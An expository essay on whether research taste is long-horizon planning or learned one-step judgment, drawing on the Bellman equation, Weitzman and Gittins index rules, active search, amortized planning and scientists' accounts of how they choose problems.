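# Is scientific research taste long-range planning or a learned one-step judgment?

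## What research taste is, and what it would mean for it to be planning

Research taste is the skill of making good research choices when nobody can look up or calculate the right answer, such as which problem to work on, which experiment to run next, and when to give up. Scientists credit taste to colleagues whose projects keep turning out to be worth the effort, and AI researchers now ask whether language models can have it too. How the skill works is in dispute. People with taste may be planning many steps ahead, or they may have learned to recognize the best option directly.

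Suppose a biologist has twelve weeks of laboratory time and three candidate projects. She could extend her last study to a second cell type, which would almost certainly produce a small, sound paper. She could build an automatic imaging rig that would make next year's experiments cheaper. Or she could investigate why a few cultures survived a drug that should have killed them.

A planner works through what would come after each choice. Say she values the extension at 10 on an arbitrary scale of scientific worth. The rig has a 60% chance of working and would be worth 20 if it did, so its expected value is 12. Repeating the odd result takes two weeks, and she gives it a 20% chance of being real. If it is real, the remaining ten weeks lead to a finding worth 50. If it isn't, she returns to the extension with less time and gets 8. The expected value of repeating the result is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 ×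 8 = 16.4, so she chooses that. This is explicit planning, which means choosing an option by representing later steps and their results and comparing where the sequences lead.

One-step judgment means scoring the available options directly, without working through the steps that would follow each one. A one-step judge reads the three descriptions and the surviving cultures strike her as the best project, because the effect is clean, cheap to repeat and has no known explanation. She never thinks about week three. She may well choose the same project as the planner, and in much less time.

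Planning and one-step judgment can lead to different choices when a later option changes. If a rival laboratory publishes the extension on the morning of the decision, the planner loses it both as a project and as her fallback. The oddity is now worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10, less than the rig's 12, so she switches to the rig. A judge who scores the cultures only by what she can see of them doesn't switch, because they haven't changed. But she may have learned from earlier disappointments to mark down any long shot that leaves her with nothing if it fails, in which case she switches too. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of whether someone is planning. Asking her doesn't help much either, because look-ahead (representing the results of possible next steps before choosing) can be quick and silent, in a person's head or inside a neural network.

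### The choices that taste covers

Picking a project is the most visible use of taste, and some writers limit the term to that. *Practicing AI research*, an essay on research as a trainable skill, uses "research taste" only for coming up with a topic and selecting it, and counts experiment design as a separate skill. Others define taste more broadly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models against human experts, contrasts taste with implementation, which means writing code, debugging and running experiments. Taste then covers everything that determines what to implement: which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running, and what to conclude from the results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what to read.

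The wide definition suits the question of planning better because all these choices require committing effort before knowing what it will bring. Once the biologist has settled on her surviving cultures, she has to decide whether to repeat the test with a fresh batch of the drug or go straight to sequencing the cells. In week four, she must choose whether to investigate a plate that looks wrong, which may be contamination or a second clue. In week nine, with half an answer, she has to decide whether to stop.

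Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, describe a machine learning project that trained AI agents to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The trained agents beat a simpler method by between 5.5 and 14.5 points, depending on the size of the model and the test. The project could next give the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations from paper to paper, or it could let human experts approve and redirect the agents' decisions. The researchers on the project recommended the citation tools, but the results so far don't show that the other direction is wrong, and no score exists yet for comparing the two.

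Experienced people often disagree about such choices. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals and checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others. Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, which is about chance. After the researchers talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgments they held with strong confidence. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found similar disagreement in the study of American politics. They had doctoral candidates in the field compare AI-written proposals with condensed versions of a leading political scientist's published papers. The newest models' proposals mostly won on study design and mostly lost on the worth of the question, but the human graders did not agree consistently on which questions were worth more.

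So taste in the wide sense may be several abilities that improve at different speeds, and it isn't clear that there is one shared standard for choosing questions. This is as much a problem if taste is planning as if it is one-step judgment, because someone had to supply the 50 in the biologist's calculation before it could be used to plan.

### Three meanings of "long-range"

When people call taste long-range, they may mean any of three quantities. The goal horizon is the time between a choice and the payoff it is meant to produce. The computation horizon is the number of future steps the chooser represents while choosing. The training horizon is the time between a choice and the feedback the chooser learns from.

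The goal, computation and training horizons can easily differ. Suppose the biologist cares about the surviving cultures because they might explain drug resistance, perhaps ten years from now. Her goal horizon is ten years, but her computation horizon is one step, because she picks the cultures at a glance. Her training horizon is less than a day, because she learned to judge such things as a student by bringing ideas to a supervisor who told her the same afternoon which were any good. By contrast, a technician who fits forty bookings onto a shared microscope so that everyone finishes by Friday has a goal horizon of days and a computation horizon of many steps.

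An afternoon's feedback from a supervisor can teach a researcher about a ten-year payoff because the supervisor has seen dozens of projects through to the end, and his quick verdict draws on how they went. *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of suggestions for researchers who want to train their taste, offers another way to save time. Anyone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and when another group publishes results on one of the untried ideas, they can learn how it turned out without running the project themselves.

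Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, do the same thing on a large scale. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure a paper's impact by its expected citations, added up year after year without an end date:

I(p) = lim (N → ∞) Σ E[c_t(p)], summed over the years t = 1 to N,

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication. In practice they cut the sum off after finitely many years. They then train a model on pairs of papers from the same field and period to say which of the two has drawn more citations. The goal horizon is as long as a definition can make it, while the model learns at once whether it was right, since the citations have already come in. The model does write out some reasoning before it answers. In the example that Tong and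 colleagues print, it weighs how general each topic is and how quickly each paper is likely to gather citations, and it doesn't trace what anyone would do next with either paper. That is one-step judgment, even though it takes several paragraphs.

Citations are useful as a fast training signal for the long-term worth of research only to the extent that they reflect that worth. Trehan and Chopra object that such measures capture the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of journals and conferences, and network effects more than the quality of research.

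### Machine-learning terms

AI systems are useful for this question because their builders set the three horizons more or less directly. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It can be treated as a policy, which is any rule that takes a situation and returns an action. The rule "when a result is odd, clean and easy to repeat, repeat it" is a small policy.

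A value function assigns each situation the total payoff expected from that point on. Search is the process of generating possible continuations and comparing them. The planner used search to work out that following the oddity was worth 16.4; a good value function would return roughly that number without searching. Since a search has to stop somewhere, it usually relies on a value function or some rougher estimate to score the points where it stops.

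Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where no automatic score exists, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to supply one. Tong and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a judging model, with a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The judge then serves as the reward model for a second system, called the policy, which reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, for example, an idea that beats two of its three rivals gets two-thirds. Nobody carries out any of the ideas during this training.

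Search in AI research agents often means running experiments, rather than doing arithmetic like the biologist's. The agent used in *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) builds its search tree from experiments it has run. Each node is a program with its score. The agent takes the best program so far, writes a variation on it, runs the variation, and adds the result to the tree as a new branch. Such a tree can grow to many levels even if the agent never plans more than one step ahead.

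Foster and colleagues add a model that looks at several unrun variations and picks which one to run. In preliminary tests on past runs, they counted a pick as correct if the chosen variation, or anything later built on it, reached a higher score than the alternative and its descendants did. A variation that starts badly can therefore be the right pick if it turns out to be easy to improve. The goal is several experiments away, but the model still chooses by judging the options in front of it. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because the agent builds more on variations that score well early, which gives those variations more chances to produce a high score later.

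### Four positions

One view is that research taste requires planning. Some research steps, like the imaging rig, are valuable only for what they make possible, so a researcher who doesn't consider what they lead to has no basis for judging them. This argument is strongest for new kinds of research, where past cases don't closely match the option being considered.

The opposing view is that learned judgment is enough. Someone who has seen enough choices and how they turned out can judge a new option from a single impression, without working through the chain of consequences each time. Tong and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that AI can learn scientific taste from the record of what other scientists took up. The view is weakest for options without precedent, and much of the disagreement is about how often good research depends on them.

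On a mixed view, researchers use judgment to propose experiments and planning to correct those proposals. *Research is exploration*, an online comment, describes taste as a set of rules of thumb, learned from experience with experiments, for producing and selecting experiment plans. Thinking further ahead can supplement these rules, but the commenter tentatively expects the gains to fall off sharply until new results come in. One version of the system that Foster and colleagues built partly fits this view, since it runs small pilot experiments before committing to a full one. A pilot gathers evidence, and whether it counts as planning depends on whether whoever chose it has worked out beforehand what they would do after each possible result.

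A fourth view holds that distant goals are a poor guide and that a sense of what is interesting works better. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an example that fits this view. James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws of electricity and magnetism with four short equations because he wanted a simpler account. The equations implied waves that nobody had yet detected, and those waves later became the basis of radio. Someone planning toward wireless communication in the mid-nineteenth century would have had little reason to start where Maxwell did. But one famous success is weak evidence, since it leaves out the elegant unifications that led nowhere. This view also concerns the goal horizon, while the other three positions disagree about the computation horizon. Someone who has given up on ten-year aims may still plan the next six weeks in detail.

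The answer matters for controlling AI and for forecasting its progress. If learned judgment is enough, a system trained only on people's immediate approval of its proposals might direct research well without itself pursuing distant outcomes. If planning is necessary, developers may have to build an AI scientist that does pursue them. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a split between observers who expect fully automated AI research and those who see AI as one more software tool. Full automation would require taste, among other things. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend they measured in taste into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their test also leaves out the choice of problem, and if that part of taste improves more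 slowly than the rest, 2028.9 is too early.

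## When a long plan can be replaced by a single score

The planner in the biologist's decision calculated that following up the surviving cultures was worth 16.4. Someone who already had that number, the 12 for the imaging rig and the 10 for the extension would have chosen the same project without considering week three. The mathematics of sequential decisions shows that this works for plans of any length, as long as the numbers are right. It is much harder to say whether anyone can learn or compute the right numbers.

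### The Bellman equation

Call the biologist's present situation s. It includes everything that affects what she can still achieve, such as her results so far, the projects still open to her and the weeks she has left. Write V(s) for the value of this situation if she makes the best available choice every time from then on. The mathematician Richard Bellman expressed this value in terms of the situations that could come next:

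V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here a is one of her options, r(s, a) is its immediate reward, which is negative for a loss, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads to the new situation s′. The sum covers every situation that could follow. The value of an option is its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations it may lead to, and the value of a situation is the value of its best option.

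Anyone who knows V can choose perfectly by looking one step ahead. With one decision left, this is enough because no further choices follow. With two left, V(s′) already includes the result of making the last decision well, so the option with the highest total also starts the best two-step plan. The same argument extends to three decisions, four, and so on. In the biologist's case, the 50 for a real effect stood for ten weeks of later work, and she could use it without planning those weeks.

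She can even skip the single step if she has learned the whole bracket in the equation, usually written Q(s, a), as a score for taking option a in situation s. She then only has to compare scores. So one-step judgment can in principle match a perfect planner, however distant the goal.

The scores don't have to be exact either. Since 16.4 and 12 differ by 4.4, she would still choose the cultures over the rig if each estimate were wrong by 2. But errors of that size can change her choice when two options have nearly equal scores, and they can add up over a long series of choices.

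In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) wrote out the Bellman equation for deciding in which order to try a list of projects. Solving it directly is difficult because it requires a value for every possible set of untried projects, paired with every possible best result so far. With twenty projects, there are more than a million possible sets of untried projects. But Weitzman also found that, under certain conditions, the problem can be solved without computing those values.

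### Weitzman's rule

In Weitzman's problem, each project costs c to try and yields a payoff X, and the chooser knows the odds in advance. She tries projects one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best result. A company looking for a cheaper way to make one product is in this position, because it will use only one process however many it develops. Each project has an index z, which solves

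c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. To read the equation, imagine that she already has a result worth z. Trying the project improves on that result by X − z if X is larger, and by nothing otherwise. The index is the value of z at which the average improvement exactly equals the cost. If her result in hand is worth less than z, the project is worth trying, and if it is worth more, the project isn't.

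Weitzman proved that the best policy is always to try the project with the highest index, and to stop once the best result so far exceeds every remaining index. This is called an index rule because it scores each option on its own and picks the highest-scoring one, without comparing sequences of options.

Suppose projects A and B each cost 10. A has a 50% chance of paying 100, B has a 20% chance of paying 240, and a failed project pays nothing. On average A nets 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 and B nets 0.2 × 240 − 10 = 38, so A looks slightly better. But B has the higher index. Solving 10 = 0.5 × (100 − z) gives z = 80 for A, and solving 10 = 0.2 × (240 − z) gives z = 190 for B.

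Comparing the two orders confirms that she should start with B. If B succeeds, she stops, because A can't beat 240. If B fails, she tries A, which nets 40 on average. Starting with B is therefore worth −10 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 40 = 70. If she starts with A and it pays 100, B is still worth trying, since a 20% chance of gaining another 140 is worth 28 and B costs only 10. She therefore tries both projects whether or not A succeeds, which is worth −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 68. Starting with B is worth 2 more because it gives her a 20% chance of saving the 10 that A costs.

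In Weitzman's own example, a research department could develop two processes, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and with interest at 10% per period it is worth 55.5 on its own, against 19.7 for omega. Yet the department should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, while the plan that begins with alpha is worth 55.9. Weitzman's formula, adjusted for the delay, gives omega the higher index, about 58 against about 56 for alpha.

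In these examples, planning one step ahead does worse than following a good score. Someone who looks one step ahead sees 40 for A and 38 for B, and starts with A. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe a similar case where looking one step ahead loses only 0.1 out of 11.4, but they note that the loss can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

The index depends only on outcomes above z. How badly a project fails doesn't affect it, because the chooser can always fall back on something else. A researcher could learn to try cheap long shots early whenever only the best result matters, and she would often start with the same project as a full plan would.

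An index can also be used to decide when to stop. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, describes the simplest case, where every trial has the same known odds and the only decision is whether to make another. Suppose each compound a chemist tests costs 10 and is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. If delay doesn't reduce a compound's value, Weitzman's equation gives an index of about 55. She should keep testing until she finds a compound worth more than that, and she doesn't need to estimate how many tests it will take.

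### The Gittins index

In Weitzman's model, a researcher learns a project's worth all at once, but in most research she learns it in stages. The Gittins index extends the same idea to projects that change as someone works on them. A project's index is the fixed sum that would make a researcher indifferent between continuing the project and taking the money to abandon it for good, given the project's current state.

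Suppose a project starts with a pilot study that costs 2 and has a 20% chance of looking promising. If it does, the main study is just like project A, with a cost of 10 and a 50% chance of paying 100. If it doesn't, the main study is sure to fail. The index of this project is 60. Suppose the researcher has an offer of 60 that stays open throughout. After a promising pilot, she would run the main study, which is worth −10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. After a disappointing one, she would take the 60. Running the pilot is therefore worth −2 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 60, the same as taking the offer immediately. If the pilot looks promising, the project's index rises to 80.

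Finding the 60 took some planning, because it depends on the main study that may follow, but that planning concerned only one project. With ten projects, the researcher calculates or estimates an index for each and picks the project with the highest one, without considering the enormous number of ways to switch among them.

Scully and Terenin prove that, under certain conditions, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks a project with the highest Gittins index. The best-known application is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns their odds by playing. Scully and Terenin retell an anecdote in which a colleague asked a well-known researcher what he would say if someone had solved this problem, and he replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that can be solved.

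The theorem requires strict conditions. The chooser works on one project at a time, and the others stay as they were until she returns to them. Nothing she does or learns in one project may affect another. She knows the odds for each stage of each project, and she can decide whether to continue a project but not how. Payoffs add up over time, and either the work is certain to end or each step of delay reduces a payoff's value by a constant factor. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile" because it depends on these conditions, but they also report several problems outside them where choosing by the index still performs very well.

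Real research routinely breaks the conditions. A result in one project changes what a scientist expects from the next, rivals publish, and equipment bought for one study makes another cheaper. The Gittins theorem shows that the length of a plan isn't by itself an obstacle to scoring, since an index can stand in for a plan with hundreds of steps. But dependence between projects is an obstacle, so the theorem doesn't establish that research taste can be one-step judgment.

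### When one project changes another

Project C costs 10 and pays nothing, but it raises A's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. C might be building a better microscope or cleaning a dataset. Suppose only A and C are available and each can be tried once. Doing A alone is worth 40. Doing C and then A is worth −10 − 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 70.

Weitzman's rule fails here. Since C never yields a reward, its index z solves 10 = max(0 − z, 0), so z = −10, the lowest index of the three projects. Someone who follows the indices does A first and never does C, and so gives up 30.

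A value function over the whole situation has no such problem. Once C is done, the situation "A available, with a 90% chance of success" has a value of 80. Choosing C now is therefore worth −10 + 80 = 70, while choosing A now is worth 40. The researcher can pick C in one step, without thinking about A as a second step, if she has already learned the value of having a strong version of A available. She still has to score C in light of what else is on her list, because she can't judge it from its description alone.

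The best use of C also depends on the rest of the list. If B is also available, the researcher should start with B and turn to C and A only if B fails. That plan is worth −10 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 70 = 94. Starting with C is worth 92, because there is a 20% chance that B succeeds and the money spent on C is wasted. So "build tools first" and "never build tools" would both be wrong as fixed habits here. A good judge must have learned that a tool is valuable when the work it supports is likely to go ahead.

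The same applies when the rival laboratory publishes the biologist's fallback project. A judge whose scores took the fallback into account could respond to that news with no more planning than before. In both cases, whether the judge can respond depends on how much of the situation the judge considers.

A single score can still work when projects are linked in certain ways. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that when a searcher learns about the odds while trying options, simple index rules remain optimal for a large class of ways of learning. In general, though, Weitzman expected correlated payoffs to make the best strategy very complicated. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a project whose result reveals a lot about the others should come earlier, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier.

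Other changes to the problem also change the best order of testing. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) let the chooser adopt an option without testing it, as a laboratory might adopt a standard method without a pilot. This saves the cost of testing and can change both the best order and the best time to stop.

A limit on the number of trials has a similar effect. With money for only one trial, the researcher should choose A, which nets 40, over B, which nets 38, although B has the higher index. With money for two, she should start with B. C is worthless with one trial left and valuable with two. The projects are the same in each case, so a score can get every case right only if it also takes the remaining budget into account.

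### Projects that lead to further work

An index rule can sometimes handle projects that lead to further work. This matters because research is often valuable for what it makes possible later, which is the main reason to think that taste must involve planning. Scully and Terenin include "branching bandits", in which working on one project can produce several new ones, among the problems that the Gittins index solves optimally. The parent project's index then has to include the likely value of its descendants.

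A project's index can include later work that the project makes possible, but not work that was already available. If the biologist's imaging rig lets her start a line of experiments that nobody could do before, the rig's index can include them. If the rig makes her existing experiments cheaper, it resembles project C, and she has to judge it together with those experiments. Most research tools probably do some of both.

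The simplest kind of further work is the next stage of the same project. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies projects that bring a return only when every stage is complete, but which the researcher can abandon at any point. The option to abandon is worth a lot. In the earlier example of the pilot study, a researcher who had to commit to both stages in advance would pay 12 for a 10% chance of 100 and lose 2 on average. If she can stop after a disappointing pilot, the project is worth −2 + 0.2 × 40 = 6. Someone who looked only at the pilot's own result would see a cost of 2 and no return.

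Roberts and Weitzman reduced the decision to a single comparison. Let C now stand for the expected cost of finishing the project, μ for its expected final benefit, and σ for the uncertainty about that benefit, measured as a standard deviation. The researcher should continue exactly when

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ. Suppose the expected benefit is zero, the cost of finishing is 10 and σ is 20. Committing to finish would lose 10 on average, but the right-hand side is about 16, so the researcher should carry on for now. At this stage she should stop only if the expected benefit is below about −10, which is possible because a new method can turn out worse than the old one. When half the cost remains, σ has halved too and the cutoff is about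 −5, so a smaller disappointment is enough to stop her.

Roberts and Weitzman's formula replaces a plan that could involve any number of later decisions about whether to stop, and a funder could apply it with three estimates and a table of the normal distribution. But it works only if uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost and beliefs change gradually. They say the analysis doesn't cover sudden breakthroughs, which are a large part of what people hope for from exploratory research.

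### Ordering the parts of a single project

If the researcher can choose the order of the stages, Roberts and Weitzman advise starting with those that give the most information per unit of cost, so that she finds out as cheaply as possible whether to go on. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, similarly recommends doing the parts of a project in order of how informative they are per unit of time. He starts from the case of a project that fails if any of its parts fails. Many people do the easy parts first, and then discover that the hard part can't be done and their earlier work was wasted.

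In one of his examples, task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and task B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If the researcher starts with A, she has a 90% chance of going on to B, so she expects to spend 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours. If she starts with B, she expects to spend 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours. The chance that the whole project succeeds is the same in either order, so B should come first.

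Sorting the tasks by their chance of failure per hour, highest first, gives the best order, because of any two neighbouring tasks, the one with the higher ratio should go first. Task A has a ratio of 0.1 / 12, or about 0.008, and task B a ratio of 0.35 / 2 = 0.175, so B goes first. Steinhardt writes that, with more than two tasks, the method above means checking every possible order, and ten tasks have more than 3.6 million, but sorting makes this unnecessary. This is another index rule, which holds as long as the tasks are independent and the researcher learns only at the end of a task whether it has failed.

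Steinhardt's shortcut assumes instead that failure can show up at any moment during a task. It ranks tasks by their failure rate, −ln(p) / T, where p is the chance of success and T is the time the task takes. The two assumptions can order tasks differently. Suppose one task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. The short task should go first if failure shows only at the end, but the long task should narrowly go first if failure can show up earlier. Steinhardt admits that his figures are invented and that people can't estimate such chances well, so a difference this small shouldn't decide which task goes first.

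He thinks researchers gain much more by changing the tasks than by sorting them. For example, before building a large dataset, they can download a few thousand examples and check whether the data are suitable. They test every other uncertain part in the same way before carrying out the full project. This advice doesn't follow from the sorting rule, because someone first has to think of the small test.

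The rule has the same difficulty as Weitzman's. Steinhardt finds it hard to fit tools into it, because a script that speeds up later work should apparently be written early, but a researcher will know better which script to write once she has more experience. He also warns that the parts of a project often depend on one another. If a project has three steps and each can be done in ten ways, she has 30 things to try when she can test each step separately, but 1,000 when she can only judge a method in combination with the others. He suggests working out why an attempt failed, so that she can rule out a whole family of methods at once.

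### Searching for rare things on a fixed budget

Active search involves both dependence between options and a fixed budget. The aim is to find as many members of a rare class as possible with a limited number of tests. A chemist with 100,000 molecules and money for 500 experiments has this problem. Testing one molecule also gives her information about similar ones, so each result changes the odds for many of the remaining molecules.

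Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* why calculating the best plan is impractical. With n candidates and ℓ tests left, computing time grows like (2n)^ℓ. For 1,000 candidates, looking 3 tests ahead takes about 8 billion steps, and looking 10 ahead takes about 10^33. Earlier work they build on showed that a method that looks only a few tests ahead can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks slightly further.

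Jiang and colleagues also proved that no method with a practical running time can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best achievable result. In the cases they constructed for the proof, a small hidden set of candidates encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a search of practical length almost never finds that set. This limit applies to any fast method that works from the estimated odds for each candidate, whether it plans or not, so it gives no reason to prefer fast planning to learned judgment.

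Most real problems aren't designed to make the searcher fail, and for these Jiang and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for the whole remaining budget of tests. A candidate's score is the chance that it is a target plus the number of targets expected from the tests left after it. To estimate that number, the method updates the odds for each possible result of testing the candidate, then calculates as if the searcher will spend all her remaining tests at once on the most likely candidates.

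Suppose the chemist has three tests left and wants to find as many active molecules as possible. Several unrelated molecules each have a 50% chance of being active. Another molecule has only a 40% chance, but if it is active, two of its relatives become 95% likely to be active too. If it isn't, the relatives are almost certainly inactive. Using all three tests on unrelated molecules scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 expected active molecules. Testing the molecule with relatives first, then its relatives if it is active or two unrelated molecules if it isn't, scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.76. The first result is expected to add 0.36 to what the other two tests find. This expected improvement in later decisions is called the value of information. With only one test left, there are no later decisions to improve, so she should test a molecule with a 50% chance.

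In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues searched 39,788 computer science papers for the 2,190 that had appeared at a particular machine learning conference, with a limit of 500 tests. Their budget-aware method found 189 on average. A method that looked two tests ahead found 155, and a greedy method, which always tested the likeliest candidate, found 141. For the first 80 or so tests, the budget-aware method was behind both others because it was exploring, so anyone who judged it by its early results would have rejected it.

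The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a search for alloys that form metallic glass, the budget-aware method found 466 and the two-step method 452. In drug discovery, it found 303 against 297 with one way of describing the molecules, and 276 against 261 with another. Looking further ahead helped in every case, but the two-step method lost only 2 to 6% on these problems, even though short-sighted methods can be arbitrarily bad in theory. In *Efficient Nonmyopic Batch Active Search*, a follow-up on choosing tests in groups, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) found that methods that look further ahead usually did significantly better there too.

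### Learning the score from a planner

The budget-aware score still takes a lot of computation because the method simulates the results of testing each candidate. In *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) trained a small neural network to make the same choices without this simulation. This approach, called amortized planning, trains a model on the results of planning so that it can later give similar answers without searching. Game-playing programs learn value functions in a related way.

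For each candidate, the network receives four numbers: the candidate's chance of being a target, the number of tests left, the combined chances of its nearest neighbours, and how similar those neighbours are to it. The number of neighbours depends on how many tests are left. Nguyen and colleagues ran the network on artificial search problems, computed the planner's choice in each situation the network reached, and trained the network to match it. They then tried the network on real problems with 100 tests each. The table gives the average number of targets each method found.

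| Search problem | Greedy | Planner | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing images | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Metallic glasses | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Drug discovery, about 100,000 molecules | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Drug-like molecules, 1.5 million | 11.2 | too slow | 15.5 |
| Drug discovery, 6.7 million molecules | 36.9 | too slow | 39.8 |

On the disease and clothing problems, the network kept more than 90% of the planner's advantage over the greedy method. It kept about three-quarters on the smaller drug problem and about half on metallic glasses. On metallic glasses, though, the methods performed too similarly for the difference to mean much. On the largest problem, the network took about 37 minutes per choice, and Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the planner would have needed about 10 hours.

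The network had also learned to respond to the budget. In a demonstration with 10 tests left, it chose from a small cluster of candidates that each had a 90% chance of being a target. With 100 left, it chose the centre of a large cluster whose members each had a 10% chance. It made both choices by scoring the candidates as they stood, without representing any later tests. The goal horizon was up to 100 tests, but the computation horizon was one step. The training horizon was also short, because the planner supplied the right answer immediately.

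This is good evidence that a learned score can replace a plan even when options affect one another and the budget is fixed. But the network had advantages that a young scientist lacks. Its designers already knew which four numbers mattered and exactly what counted as a target, and a planner was available to correct every mistake. In open-ended research, people have to learn from supervisors, the literature and the results of their own projects, which are much less reliable sources.

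Real laboratories seem to take the value of exploring into account, according to *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific laboratories allocate resources. The study estimates that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they hadn't explored. The pattern of their decisions fits with leaders calculating what they stand to learn, but also with leaders having a well-trained sense of which projects are informative.

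## How scientists choose what to work on

To use Weitzman's rule, a scientist would need to know the cost and the odds of every project on her list, and scientists almost never do. Some well-known researchers have described how they choose instead, but their descriptions need some caution because people can't always observe how they reach a decision. Laboratory notebooks avoid part of this problem because they record what a scientist did after each result.

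### What researchers say about their own choices

Hamming (2008) argued in *You and Your Research* that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Hamming, a mathematician, gave the talk in 1986 after thirty years at Bell Laboratories, where he had asked colleagues how they came to do what they did. He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each guarantee a Nobel Prize, but nobody there worked on them because nobody knew how to begin.

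In Hamming's experience, most great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind and look for ways to attack them. When a new idea appears, they notice that it bears on one of these problems, drop everything else and pursue it. Making the list takes years of thought about what matters, so the goals are long-term. Scientists choose which problem to pursue by recognition, and they can do it quickly because they have already thought the problem through. A quick choice may therefore still depend on planning done long before.

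Hamming set aside time for such thinking by discussing only large questions, such as how computers would change science, from Friday lunch onwards. When nine in ten experiments took place in a laboratory and one in ten on a computer, he told his vice-presidents that the proportions would reverse. He was forecasting the direction of his field, not planning the steps of a project, and he used the forecast to decide where in the field to work.

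Hamming also favoured building general methods. One Friday, depressed at the prospect of solving one problem after another, he resolved to prepare for all of next year's problems before he knew what they were. Like project C, which yielded nothing itself but improved project A, a general method is worth building only for the work it supports. Hamming couldn't have compared sequences of later steps, because he didn't know the later problems, but he judged that a whole class of them would come. He also repeated a story against building first, though he couldn't vouch for it. In the story, physicists at Berkeley had data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but they hadn't analysed it because they were busy building more equipment.

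Problems vary in how tractable they are. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, an essay on running a laboratory, the biologist Alon (2009) rates problems by feasibility and interest. Feasibility is roughly how long the project should take, given the skills and equipment available, and interest is how much it should add to knowledge. A researcher can rule out any problem that is worse than another on both scales.

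Suppose a student is choosing among four projects. The first should take 6 months and rates 3 out of 10 for interest, the second 12 months and 6, the third 14 months and 5, and the fourth 36 months and 9. She can rule out the third because the second is both quicker and more interesting. Alon would choose among the other three by career stage. A new student needs the quickest one for encouragement, while someone starting a laboratory may want the hardest, provided it divides into smaller projects.

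Alon's method scores options rather than comparing plans, although scientists may have to think through the work to estimate how long it will take. Alon relies on feeling for the interest score. He suggests that scientists ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth, and he gives more weight to ideas that have kept coming back for months or years than to ideas from the last few days.

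Yet Alon wants researchers to choose slowly. New students and postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory are not allowed to commit to a problem for three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning. He expects much of the plan to fail. In a typical project, as he describes it, a researcher starts with question A and aims for answer B, but her experiments stop working and she enters a confused period that he calls "the cloud". There she may notice a new problem, C, and Alon thinks she should switch to it if it is more interesting and more feasible than B.

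If projects often go this way, the expected value of reaching B is a poor measure of a project's worth. A planner could add a value for the unexpected problems a project may turn up, but she couldn't list those problems in advance. She would have to estimate their value from the kind of project, and experience with similar projects is probably the best basis for that.

In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman (2020) distinguishes idea-driven research, where someone reads a paper and sees how to improve on it, from goal-driven research, where someone picks a new capability and works on whatever brings it closer. He recommends having a goal. His first, during his doctorate in machine learning, was to make a robot tie knots in rope. Unexpected subproblems came up, and his work on one of them, planning efficient movements, became more influential than anything else from the project.

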